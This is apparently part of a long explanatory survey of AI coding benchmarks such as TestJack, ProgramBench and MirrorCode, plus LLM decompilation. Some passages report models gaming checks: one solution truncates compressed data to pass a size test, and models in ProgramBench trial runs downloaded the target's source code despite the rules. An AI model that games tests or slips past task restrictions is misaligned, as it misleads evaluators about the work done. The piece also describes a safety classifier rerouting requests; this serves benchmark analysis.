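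In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept incorrect solutions. They took 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks and had a language model check each one for unmet requirements and write a new test for every suspected error. A new test counted only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it, the solution under examination failed it, and a second model agreed that the task description required the behaviour it checked.

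One of their examples comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing projects. The task involved saving compressed snapshots of a program's state, and a test checked that one piece of compressed data was smaller than another. The model's code cut off the end of the data whenever it was too long. The result was shorter, as the test required, but no longer valid compressed data. A test that decompressed the data would have caught this.

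Another DeepSWE solution contained what looks like an honest mistake. The task was to let a programming language assign values to list positions at regular intervals, forwards or backwards. The model's code copied the values one at a time, which can fail when they come from the same list they are being written to. Reversing the list 1, 2, 3 this way gives 1, 2, 1, because the code overwrites the 3 before copying it. The benchmark's tests missed the error because they only used separate lists.

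In all, Yao and colleagues rejected 34.4% of the solutions that had passed. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose designers had written their tests to avoid such weaknesses. The standard was strict, since a single unmet requirement was enough to reject a solution, and larger tasks have more requirements to miss. The method also relied on language models to interpret what a description implies. But each rejection comes with a test that anyone can rerun, which makes it easier to check than a reviewer's opinion.

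A set of tests that looks comprehensive can still miss a whole category of behaviour. Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes all of the more than 900 programs in a test suite that developers use to check GCC. Zhao and colleagues found that it also accepts many invalid programs, such as one that gives three inputs to a function that takes two. The suite missed this because it only checks that valid programs run correctly.

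A benchmark can contain both over-strict and over-lenient tests, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. Their effects on the average score may partly cancel out, but models can still be ranked wrongly, because over-strict tests favour a model that remembers or guesses the original programmer's choices, while over-lenient tests favour one that leaves out whatever the tests don't check.

E2E-SWE tried to prevent both faults by writing the tests first and then a specification that covered everything in them. Where a test depended on a choice that the specification left open, either the choice was added to the specification or the test was changed to accept any reasonable answer. A language model then reviewed the failures in 744 attempts and judged that a fault in the task had changed the outcome in only 2.2% of them. The model did not look for wrong programs among the successes, so this review could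 find only tests that were too strict.

### How much design the specification supplies

A common objection to specification tasks is that a detailed specification already contains much of the design. Its author has decided what the program should do, how to divide it into parts and how the parts communicate, so the model only has to implement each part.

This is largely true of Commit0 and NL2Repo-Bench. *NL2Repo-Bench* lists architecture design among the tasks an agent must do on its own, but a document that names every file and function leaves few architectural decisions to make. *Repo0* (2026) identifies a similar problem in RepoCraft, a benchmark based on six large Python projects. For that study, two engineers rewrote the task descriptions to remove hints about file structure, internal design and individual functions, but kept the requirements for what the software should do.

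The objection applies less to E2E-SWE, where the specification describes how users interact with the program and leaves the internal structure open. Models appear to use that freedom to plan. For 11 of the 13 models studied, the longest stretch of reasoning typically came within the first 12 steps of a run that could last dozens or hundreds of steps. SpecBench's database tasks also left a major design problem to the model. The specification listed the features, but the model had to work out how they would share information, and that was often where it failed.

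A prescribed design does not necessarily make a task easier. Much of the detail in an NL2Repo-Bench document is there so that the model's code will fit the original tests, and the model has to get every name in it exactly right.

Defenders of specification tasks can reply that programmers ordinarily turn specifications into working code as part of their job. Compaq's second programmer did this when writing a new BIOS, as does anyone who implements a published standard. Ding, Bi and colleagues describe a modern version in which a person and a language model first agree on a specification and an agent then builds the software alone. Their benchmark tests only the building stage.

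The reply is a convincing defence of the task's realism, but a high score still isn't evidence that a model can decide what to build, or find out what users need when nobody has written it down. Programmers can also ask about unclear points, whereas most of these benchmarks supply one document and no one to answer questions. GPT-5 often stopped to check with the user, which severely lowered its score on NL2Repo-Bench but might have been useful in an office. Some newer experiments reveal the specification gradually, and in others a project's maintainers judge whether they would accept the code.

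Ding, Bi and colleagues see rebuilding tasks as complementary to their own, and suggest that discovering the requirements may sometimes be harder than implementing them. They point out that rebuilding tasks need a reference program that runs by itself and responds to commands, which rules out many of the libraries that specification benchmarks use.

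## ProgramBench: rebuilding a program from its executable and documentation

ProgramBench contains 200 programs that meet this requirement. Yang and colleagues collected them from GitHub and released the benchmark in May 2026. Like `fold`, they all run from the command line. The largest group, 31 programs, processes text, and another 26 manage files and disks. Others compress data, check source code for mistakes or run simple games in a text window. Three of the best known are FFmpeg, which converts audio and video; the database SQLite; and the interpreter for the PHP language. The median project has 8,635 lines of code, 22 contributors and nearly eight years of history. Projects range from 212 to about 2.7 million lines.

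### What the agent receives

The agent works in a container, an isolated computing environment with its own files and, here, no internet connection. The container holds the executable, its user documentation and the tools needed to write programs in C, C++, Rust, Go or Python. The agent must write source code, in any language, and a script that compiles it. It has up to 1,000 steps and six hours, and each command can run for at most three minutes. If a command prints more than 10,000 characters, the agent sees only the first and last 5,000.

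The scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has the model work through ordinary terminal commands, with no special tools for planning or editing files. Yang and colleagues chose it so that differences in score would come from the models rather than from the software around them. The scores may therefore understate what a model can do with the richer tools its maker supplies.

Some hidden tests use input files such as images, audio clips or spreadsheets. A model without internet access might be unable to make these, so the container includes them. It doesn't include ordinary text files, so an agent rebuilding the PHP interpreter has to write its own PHP test programs. Eighteen tasks involve network tools, which the agent can test against a server it starts on the same machine. The benchmark leaves out programs that cannot work offline, such as a chess client that finds opponents through a website.

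The instructions forbid the agent to look for the source code, read the machine code, or use tracing tools that record a program's requests to the operating system. They also forbid submitting a "wrapper", a few lines of code that pass every command on to the original executable. The prompt warns that the records of runs that break the rules will go on an "online wall of shame". Before grading, the designers delete every copy of the original executable, so a wrapper would not work. They also cut off internet access after models downloaded the source code in trial runs.

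A task counts as resolved if the agent's program passes every hidden test, and as almost resolved if it passes at least 95% of them. The organisation of the code does not affect the result. John Yang, the lead author, told Snorkel AI, a data company, that a model scoring 80% with everything in single Python files would have reached "a meaningful end state", though one could ask more of it.

### From a GitHub project to a sealed task

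An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the construction work, with a spending limit of $3 each for compiling the program, writing the tests and preparing the documentation.

The designers looked for projects in compiled languages, which usually produce an executable that runs on its own. They didn't require a project to have tests already, and 59 of the 200 had none. Most of the others had mainly unit tests, which call a program's internal functions and so can't be used to judge a rebuild. The agent first had to compile the project and record the commands that worked. This step was usually the most expensive, because it had to read each project's build instructions and sometimes find missing components.

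The agent then wrote behavioural tests. It could run the program and read its source code, documentation and existing tests. As it worked, it measured line coverage, the share of source lines that run during at least one test, and wrote more tests to reach the remaining lines. Yang and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. A single request for a full set of tests produced an average of 27.8 per program, and six separate requests, on topics such as options, configuration files and help text, produced 51.7. The coverage-guided method typically produced about 750. The final benchmark has 248,853 tests, about a fifth of them from the projects' own test suites.

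One of these tests is for zstd, a compression program. The test compresses 4,096 random bytes and has the program check the compressed file, which should succeed. It then overwrites one byte in the middle of the file with the value 255 and repeats the check, which must now return a nonzero exit code. The test never examines the compressed file itself, so a rebuild could pass using its own file format. About one time in 256, the byte is already 255, so nothing changes and even a perfect copy of zstd fails. The designers ran each test several times on the reference program and discarded those with inconsistent results, but a few runs would usually miss a failure this rare.

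Tests written by language models are often too easy to pass. For example, a test might ask for the help text and check only that the exit code is zero, which any program that runs without crashing would satisfy. The designers therefore wrote a linter, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns. It flags tests that:

- check nothing except the exit code
- look for a piece of text shorter than 15 characters
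- accept either of two results
- ignore their own errors

The agent had to revise the flagged tests. To measure the effect of these checks, the designers ran the tests on an obviously wrong dummy program. On average, it passed 18.5% of a task's tests without the checks and 3.7% with them. The designers then removed the tests it still passed.

The linter did not eliminate every weak check. One sample test in the paper loads a small table into the database DuckDB, queries it for the names of people with a value above 150, and checks that the output contains "Bob" but not "Alice". This tests the query reasonably well, but it would accept almost any layout of the results.

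The last step was to remove clues about the original project from the container. In an early version of the pipeline, the agent compiled the program in the same container that the solving agent would later use, then deleted the source code. It often missed hidden files and compilation leftovers that revealed parts of the implementation. The designers now compile the program in one container and copy only the executable into another. They also replace the project's version history, which could identify it, with a single anonymous entry.

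### How thorough the tests are

In a sample of 100 projects, the new tests ran 79.7% of the source lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. This is a strong result for tests that can only run the program from outside, since unit tests can call internal code directly.

The new tests compare less well on the 12 projects where Yang and colleagues found good existing behavioural tests. They had higher coverage than the existing tests on six, but trailed by more than ten percentage points on four. For FFmpeg, the new tests ran 46.7% of the lines, against 59.0% for the developers' own. For Doxygen, which generates documentation from source code, the figures were 13.0% and 24.8%. A model could therefore get a perfect score on FFmpeg even though the tests run less than half of its code.

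The number of tests also overstates the number of separate checks if several tests examine the same behaviour. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a newer set of 50 tasks on the same premise, includes controls for duplicate tests, fairness and cheating.

The designers gave four models the same tasks with and without the improved checks. The stricter checks lowered pass rates by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the models stayed in the same order. The ranking is thus fairly robust, while the pass rate depends heavily on how strict the tests are and does not necessarily show how much of the program a model has rebuilt.

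### The executable as the specification

Yang and colleagues call the executable a "comprehensive but opaque oracle". An agent can use it to find out anything about the program's behaviour, but only by running the right command. They compare the agent to a developer who asks a product manager what should happen when a user chooses a certain option. Programmers do something similar when they learn the rules of a poorly documented service by trying it. On this view, deciding which commands to run, and in what order, is part of the skill being tested.

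This also determines which details a rebuild has to copy. MirrorCode uses programs picked by hand for behaviour that a human engineer could reasonably reproduce. Yang and colleagues instead allow tests of any behaviour that is the same on every run. They tried to separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of implementation but found the distinction too subjective. For example, the eighth decimal place of a result may be irrelevant in one program but essential in another that calculates a satellite's path.

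The designers looked for cases where this policy might be unfair. In five of the 200 programs, including a calculator and a package for simulating molecules, a correct rebuild might produce slightly different numbers because it does the arithmetic in another order. None of the tests for those five programs depended on such differences. The designers also found no test in the benchmark that uses an undocumented option or subcommand.

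This is good evidence that a perfect rebuild is possible, but not that a sensible amount of probing would lead to one. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so it could see a special case and write a test for it, while the agent doing the task has to suspect that the special case exists. Checking for undocumented options rules out the worst examples, but a documented option can still have undocumented limits, such as a maximum width. Critics have also complained that the documentation for some tasks is thin.

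Yang and colleagues reply that rare cases make the task difficult rather than impossible, and that a good engineer would think to test boundary conditions. They ran no trial with people, so it is unknown how well an engineer would do. They guess that an average task would take one person or a team days, weeks or even months.

### First results

The first paper tested nine models at their makers' default settings. None of them resolved a single task.

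| Model | Average share of tests passed | Almost resolved | Average model calls per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.2% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| GPT 5.4 | 38.3% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.4% | 0% | 89 | $0.33 |
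| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 0% | 124 | $0.80 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 16.9% | 0% | 18 | $0.04 |
| GPT 5 mini | 15.9% | 0% | 15 | $0.03 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest almost-resolved score, at 3% (six tasks). It led Opus 4.6 by one task, but Opus 4.6 passed slightly more tests on average, so the results don't show which model is better.

Most runs produced partly working programs. About 18% passed no more than 5% of the tests, fewer than 5% passed more than 90%, and the median run passed 32%. A resolved score of zero can therefore include both programs that barely work and programs with a few remaining faults. The share of tests passed distinguishes them better, but Yang and colleagues recommend using it only to compare models, since one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

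Programs with more code and more dependencies (outside libraries that the program relies on) were harder to rebuild. To check this, the designers gave each task a difficulty score:

difficulty = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of dependencies) − 2

A program of 8,000 lines with three dependencies has a difficulty score of about 2.5, and ten times as much code adds one point. Opus 4.7 passed 73.8% of the tests on the 28 easiest tasks (scores below 2), 52.1% on the 143 in the middle, and 25.0% on the 29 hardest (scores of 4 or more). Every other model's pass rate also fell as difficulty rose.

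The models also tended to score poorly on the same programs. They did relatively well on small tools such as fzf, which lets users search lists, and badly on FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. Across all models, the average pass rate was 27.7% for programs originally written in C or C++, compared with about 38% for those in Rust or Go. The designers attribute the gap to the size and complexity of the C and C++ projects rather than to the languages.

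### How the agents spent their effort

Yang and colleagues sorted four models' commands by purpose. Writing code made up the largest share, between 37.5% and 48.7%. Probing the reference program came second, at 22.6% for Opus 4.7 and up to 34.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reading files made up 13% to 16%.

The number of commands behind those percentages varied widely between models. The median per task was 868 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 157 for Opus 4.7, 92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17 for GPT 5.4. (One step can contain several commands, so a run can have more than 1,000 commands.) If between a quarter and a third of GPT 5.4's commands were probes, it typically used four to six commands to examine the reference program before submitting a program that faced hundreds of tests. That is a brief investigation, even though a single command can run the reference program many times.

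GPT 5.4 also revised very little. It usually wrote nearly all its code in one step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file, so comparing its draft with the reference program could not have improved the draft. The Claude models alternated between probing and writing throughout their runs.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the time and step limits did not hold the models back. In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agent decided that it had finished. In most of the other runs, Opus 4.6 reached the six-hour limit, and only one run used all 1,000 steps. Because the agents never see the hidden tests, they have to judge for themselves when a rebuild is complete, and they nearly always stopped with faults still in their programs and time left to look for them.

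It is less clear whether longer runs would have helped. Across all runs, the share of tests passed correlated only weakly with the number of model calls (0.27) and with cost (0.21). The designers think even this mostly reflects differences between models, because stronger models tend to take more steps. Sonnet 4.6 made about five times as many calls as Opus 4.7 but scored slightly lower. These correlations could still hide a real benefit from longer runs, because harder programs probably require more steps and also produce lower scores. A better experiment would give the same model different amounts of effort on the same tasks.

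### Scores since May 2026

GPT-5.5 resolved the first task within a week of the paper's release. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's designers, reported that it did so at two effort settings, "high" and "xhigh", which control how much a model reasons before it acts. It wrote the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other. Chen and colleagues also mention this one success in *SpecFirst*.

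The leaderboard that Yang and colleagues updated on 11 May listed GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort with one of 200 tasks resolved (0.5%) and 27 almost resolved (13.5%). Doroshenko (2026) recorded the same figures in *AI Benchmark Digest* two days later. The scaffold was still mini-SWE-agent, but the earlier results came from default settings, so part of the rise from 3% to 13.5% almost resolved may be due to higher effort. Effort does not explain all of the lead, because according to Lieret, GPT-5.5 was also significantly better than Opus 4.7 when both ran at xhigh.

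Later models appear to have completed more tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 7.00% for that model at maximum effort, third among 66 models. This appears to be its resolved rate on ProgramBench. The stated margin of 1.81 percentage points is consistent with 14 successes in 200 tasks.

GPT-5.5's almost-resolved score was far above its resolved score, as expected, since the 95% threshold allows dozens of failures. The remaining failures may be hard to find because each could involve a rare combination of options that the agent never tried. Some may also come from faulty tests, like the one for zstd, that no agent can reliably pass.

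Figures from other websites are hard to compare with these. AnotherWrapper (2026), which lists models' prices and test results, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first in September, but it includes only models with a published score. LLM Stats' *Program Bench* (2026) gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code a "score" of 0.536. This is probably the average share of tests passed. If so, the comparable figure for Opus 4.7 in May was 51.2%, not 3%.

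A score can also be attributed to the wrong model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards could cause requests for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, to be redirected to a less capable model. On ProgramBench, this fallback rate was 100%. The safeguards may have reacted because the phrase "reverse-engineering benchmark" appears at the start of the benchmark's prompt, and reverse engineering is also used to find security flaws. An early ProgramBench score for Fable 5 may therefore be a poor measure of that model's ability.

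The causes of the improvement since the first paper are hard to separate. The later results come from newer models, at least some of which ran at higher effort settings. AnotherWrapper also describes a version of the test with a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of a million tokens. This could matter in a task where the agent has to remember the results of hundreds of probes.

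Newer models may also have been trained on similar tasks. Yang and colleagues note that their pipeline can produce tasks for training as well as evaluation, and Vetto recommends training on such tasks because their many tests reward partial progress. Training of this kind nearly doubled a small model's score on NL2Repo-Bench but added only a few points on other coding benchmarks. If the same happened here, part of the improvement would be specific to rebuilding command-line programs.

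## MirrorCode: rebuilding with example tests and a large budget

Agents in ProgramBench had to decide for themselves when a rebuild was finished, and they usually stopped while it still had faults. In MirrorCode, agents can check their work by running about two-thirds of the grading tests, and they can keep working for days. Two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, released MirrorCode in June 2026. Epoch AI tracks progress in AI, and METR measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks, after resolving none of ProgramBench's in May.

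### Tests that the agent can run

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark with 25 command-line target programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters, and programs for cryptography and compression. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program but not read it, has the program's documentation, and works without internet access. Unlike in ProgramBench, the designers choose the programming language. The benchmark supports six languages, and the same program in a different language counts as a separate task.

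Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests. Some come from the original projects' test suites and some from real-world data, and the designers produced others with the help of a language model. Each test pairs an input with the text the original program prints, including any error messages, and the agent's version must print exactly the same text. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, so that an agent cannot succeed by storing the expected outputs in a table. The agent can use a tool called `evaluate_testcases` at any time to score its code against the visible tests. A task counts as solved only if the final program passes every test, visible and hidden.

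In principle, the visible tests contain nothing that the agent could not find out from the original program, since it could run the same inputs itself. Their value is in the choice of inputs. An option that the agent would never think of trying may well appear in one of them. If the designers picked the hidden tests at random, the chance that every test of a particular feature is hidden would be about

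0.34ᵏ

where k is the number of tests that involve the feature. This is 34% for a feature with one test, 12% for a feature with two and 4% for a feature with three. In ProgramBench it is always 100%. A MirrorCode agent that passes all the visible tests has therefore already met most of what the hidden ones check.

A simple scaffold lets the agent run terminal commands, edit files, score its code and submit the result. When the record of a run becomes too long for the model's context window, the scaffold condenses the earlier part so the agent can continue, a technique called compaction. For the paper, Epoch AI allowed each attempt a billion tokens on all but the largest programs and set no time limit. Epoch AI says many programming benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks.

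Tom Adamczewski, who helped create MirrorCode, wanted a kind of task that designers could make harder almost without limit. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an interview recorded before the benchmark's release, he describes programs ranging from tiny utilities such as `dirname` to, in principle, the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The released benchmark covers only the lower part of that range. Models could already do many of the early tasks before the team had finished the benchmark.

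### The gotree rebuild

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, which show how species or genes descend from common ancestors. It has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes Epoch AI's finding that both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt it in several programming languages for $100 to $400.

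The best of these rebuilds passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one that checks an unusual case in a little-used command for editing dates. Under MirrorCode's rule, gotree is therefore still unsolved. Epoch AI says in its announcement that the model solved it, and explains the exception in a footnote. Under ProgramBench's rules, such a program would count as almost resolved.

Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times as long as the model took. The estimate is not firm, as Adamczewski said in the earlier interview that the team's figures for human time were "guesses" with no data behind them. The example there was a different program of about the same size, the reference converter for CommonMark, a precise definition of the text-formatting language Markdown. Adamczewski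 guessed that it would take an experienced engineer several weeks, and called this "extremely speculative".

One programmer who attempted some MirrorCode tasks by hand, to provide a human comparison, wrote online that they probably never reached a perfect final score, even with a tool that automatically generates many test inputs. Bugs in the original programs caused much of the trouble, because reproducing them sometimes meant spoiling a clean design. This experience makes an estimate of weeks for gotree plausible, but it can't narrow the range.

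The line count may also overstate how hard gotree is to rebuild. Its 16,000 lines cover more than 40 commands, an average of fewer than 400 lines each, and a programmer can write many of the commands separately. A compiler of the same length would probably take more planning because its parts all depend on each other.

### Results with the paper's settings

Opus 4.7 scored highest, with the 56% announced in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as `uuid`, which generates identification codes. When a model failed to rebuild a program completely, it still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI says the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as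 a calendar.

Those scores average each model's successes and failures. If a program counts as solved when any model rebuilt it perfectly at least once, the score rises to 17 of 25, or 68%. On four more programs, the best run passed over 99% of the tests. Models did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code. They also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that verifies where emails come from.

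The successes that Clark quotes include pkl, a configuration language from Apple whose implementation has about 61,000 lines. At the time of the interview with Adamczewski, the best models had not managed to rebuild it with up to a billion tokens. The Decoder, however, reports that no model solved any program in the benchmark's "Large" group. Clark's and The Decoder's accounts can both be true if pkl belongs to the "Medium" group, or if its rebuild was nearly perfect, as gotree's was.

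Clark's summary lists another target, `qsv_select`, at 87,000 lines of code, although it only selects and reorders the columns of a table. The count probably covers all of qsv, the much larger toolkit that contains this command, so a model that rebuilds `qsv_select` has not written the equivalent of an 87,000-line program.

One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. If that program was in the Large group, the run did not solve it completely. Newer models sometimes cost more to run than older ones and sometimes less. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1.

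### The later leaderboard

Epoch AI also keeps a leaderboard, but its settings differ from the paper's, so the scores are not directly comparable. It uses only the 15 medium and large programs, including two that Epoch AI keeps private. Agents rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Each model gets three attempts at each task, or 90 in all. An attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and last up to seven days, a time limit that would have cut off the 19-day run.

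In early August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led this leaderboard with 64%. That score is not directly comparable with the best score in June, which was eight percentage points lower. The leaderboard is harder than the paper's version because it drops the small programs, which nearly every model solves, but easier because its budget is ten times as large. Small differences between models also mean little, since each program is worth almost seven points.

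Fable 5's score is also hard to compare with its ProgramBench results, because of the redirected requests that *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. The cleanest comparison between the two benchmarks is still from spring 2026, when Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on both.

### Why ProgramBench gave a different picture

When the first ProgramBench results came out in May, Epoch AI had published only preliminary MirrorCode results, on four programs, but they already contrasted clearly with ProgramBench's. One of MirrorCode's authors wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that Claude Opus 4.6 could rebuild almost every program in MirrorCode up to the size of gotree. The author suspected that the ProgramBench team had not got the models to perform as well as they could, that ProgramBench's tasks were unfair or impossible under the rules, or both.

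A critic replied that the results were consistent because the benchmarks measured different things. ProgramBench was harder, and MirrorCode mostly tested whether models could write routine programs of moderate length. The critic thought most second-year students could write a good version of the calendar program `cal`, for example. Only pkl, among the programs in the preliminary results, came close to SQLite or FFmpeg in complexity, and Opus 4.6 had failed on it.

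The MirrorCode author disagreed on each point, and argued that SQLite and FFmpeg were among the hardest programs in ProgramBench rather than typical ones. The attempts at pkl had stopped at a billion tokens, or about $550, and a larger budget might have been enough. The author would also bet against an average computer science student matching all 1,365 of the test cases for `cal` in three days. Opus 4.7 later succeeded with pkl, which fits the author's view, though both the model and the budget had changed.

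The table compares the two benchmarks as their first full papers used them.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Grading tests the agent can run | About 66% | None |
| Documentation | Included | Included, but thin for some programs |
| Limits on each attempt | A billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Scaffold | Terminal, file editor, scoring tool, compaction | Terminal commands only |
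| Programs | 25, picked by hand | 200, from a largely automated process |
| Needed to solve a task | Every test | Every test |
| Claude Opus 4.7's result | 56% solved | 0% resolved, 3% almost resolved |

Both benchmarks require a perfect result, so the scoring rule cannot explain the gap. MirrorCode's individual tests are, if anything, stricter, because the output text must be identical, whereas a ProgramBench test may only check for a particular word. The gap also remains when partial success counts. Opus 4.7 passed 51.2% of ProgramBench's tests on average, while models that fell short on MirrorCode typically passed 90% or more of its tests.

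Program size explains only part of the difference. ProgramBench includes FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, which are far larger than anything a model has rebuilt in MirrorCode. But half of ProgramBench's programs are at most about half as long as gotree, and Opus 4.7 did not complete any of those either, although models had little trouble with MirrorCode's small programs.

But line counts are a rough guide, because they leave out the libraries a program relies on, which the agent may have to write replacements for. Yang and colleagues give a median of ten such dependencies per program. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's launch notice argued that MirrorCode's programs are mostly collections of standard functions, which models can write one at a time, with little overall design. This seems fair for gotree but less so for pkl, and ProgramBench also contains many simple tools.

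Rebuilding gotree in MirrorCode with Opus 4.7 cost about 66 times the model's average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, and took more than twice the six hours that ProgramBench allows. But raising ProgramBench's limits alone would have changed little, because its agents nearly always stopped before reaching them.

If the scoring tool reports that 40 visible tests are still failing, the agent has a reason to continue and can see which inputs to work on next. Adamczewski said in the interview that models can keep going for many times the length of their context window because they can roughly track their progress. A ProgramBench agent can compare its draft with the original program, but only on inputs it creates itself.

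Direct evidence that seeing the tests matters comes from NL2Repo-Bench, where models code from a specification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed six times as many libraries when it could see all the grading tests, though the effect on its average score was much smaller. MirrorCode shows agents only some of its tests, so the benefit may be smaller there, but the agents also have much more time to use them.

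Both scaffolds are simple, so they differ less than you might expect from the scores. MirrorCode's file editor is a convenience, since the agent can already edit files from the terminal. Compaction is essential for a run of several days but would matter much less in ProgramBench's shorter runs. The scoring tool is the most important addition, though it would be useless without visible tests.

Some evidence supports the criticism that Yang and colleagues did not bring out the models' full ability. They used default settings, and GPT-5.5 soon did better at a higher effort setting, though it was also a newer model. But it still resolved only one task, far fewer than it solved in MirrorCode.

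Documentation is the hardest of these factors to judge across 200 programs. Epoch AI states that the MirrorCode agent has enough information for every task to be fair, and its team spent much time removing programs that did not meet this standard. For ProgramBench, another participant in the Hacker News discussion opened the FFmpeg container and found a short introductory file that referred readers to the online manual, which the agent could not access. FFmpeg can print a list of its options, but the list explains little about how each one behaves.

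Some of ProgramBench's tests appear to be unfair. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an online post, reports that the hidden tests for seqtk, a tool for handling biological sequences, use two subcommands that the documentation given to the agent does not mention. This conflicts with the designers' own audit, which found no such case. Vetto also found defects when it audited the released tasks, but it had an interest in reporting them because it was preparing an alternative.

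A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, so a few impossible tests can put many tasks out of reach. If one test in 1,000 were impossible, and such tests were spread at random, roughly half of the tasks would be impossible to resolve. This may explain some of the zeros, but it cannot explain why the average share of tests passed was 51.2%, because so few impossible tests would lower that share by less than a percentage point. Later models have also resolved several tasks, so at least those were possible.

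In an interview with Snorkel AI, John Yang recalled that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. Models later solved most of it, but OpenAI's audit found many unfair tests in SWE-bench, so the precedent partly supports both sides.

On this evidence, the visible tests and the long runs they make worthwhile are the most likely main cause of the gap. Harder programs, low effort settings and faulty tests probably each added to it. Researchers could check this directly by giving agents the same MirrorCode programs with and without the visible tests, while keeping the model, scaffold and budget fixed.

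## Tests that let the model read the machine code

In binary-analysis tasks, unlike in ProgramBench and MirrorCode, the model can inspect the contents of the executable. How much this helps depends on what information the compiler left in the file.

### What compilation discards and keeps

The C function below checks a line width by the same rule as BusyBox's `fold`, which accepts widths from 1 to 10,000.

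```
#define MAX_WIDTH 10000

/* Refuse widths that make no sense. */
int width_ok(int width)
{
    return width > 0 && width <= MAX_WIDTH;
}
```

An optimising compiler, which rearranges code to make it run faster, can reduce this to five machine instructions. A disassembler would list them like this:

```
xor    eax, eax
sub    edi, 1
cmp    edi, 9999
setbe  al
ret
```

The code receives the width in `edi` and returns the answer in `eax`, two of the processor's small storage slots. It subtracts 1 from the width and checks that the result is at most 9,999. This single comparison rejects widths below 1 as well as those above 10,000, because `setbe` treats the result as unsigned, meaning never negative. Subtracting 1 from zero therefore gives 4,294,967,295 instead of −1, and negative widths also become huge numbers, so they all exceed the limit.

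A decompiler might turn the instructions back into this:

```
bool FUN_00101140(int param_1)
{
    return param_1 - 1U < 10000;
}
```

The comment and all the original names have gone, and the decompiler has made up new names from the function's address and the parameter's position. Two comparisons have become one, and the return type has changed. But the function still gives the right answer for every width. The `U` marks the number as unsigned, and without it the decompiled function would accept zero and negative widths.

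Executables also keep text such as error messages and, unless the developers strip them out, many function names.

Disassembly is fairly mechanical, although the tool has to work out where each function begins and where some of the jumps lead. Decompilation involves more guesswork. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The decompiler translates the instructions into a notation that is the same for all processors, works out which jumps form loops and conditions, infers the variables and their types, and prints the result, usually as C. Two widely used decompilers are IDA Pro, a commercial product, and Ghidra, from the US National Security Agency.

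### Decompiling with language models

In 2024, researchers released LLM4Decompile, a family of language models that translate the disassembled code of a single function into C. The models had between 1.3 and 33 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. One version was trained on 15 billion tokens, but many of those came from incomplete code that researchers had artificially filled in so that it would compile.

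Tan, Tian and colleagues set out to provide more realistic examples in *Decompile-Bench* (2025). They compiled 3,961 open-source C and C++ projects at four levels of optimisation, which produced about 100 million compiled functions. They then had to match each one to its source code. A compiler can record which source line each instruction came from, but optimisation scrambles these records, partly because the compiler often copies a short function into the functions that call it. For each compiled function, the researchers therefore looked up every source function that contained any of the recorded lines and chose the one with the largest overlap. After they removed library code and duplicates, two million pairs remained.

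Their main measure is re-executability. If s is the original function, d the decompiled one and T a set of test inputs, then

d is re-executable if d(x) = s(x) for every x in T

This tests the behaviour of a single function, which must also compile to pass. The table shows results on HumanEval's short exercises, which the researchers translated into C and C++.

| Decompiler | Re-executable, no optimisation | Re-executable, highest optimisation |
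|---|---|---|
| IDA Pro | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| LLM4Decompile, 1.3 billion parameters | 26.2% | 13.4% |
| The same model after training on Decompile-Bench | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model after the same training | 61.6% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a general model | 65.9% | 39.0% |

The extra training used a tenth of the new pairs. Training on the same number of unfiltered pairs lowered the smaller model's score on unoptimised code to 24.7%, so filtering mattered more than quantity.

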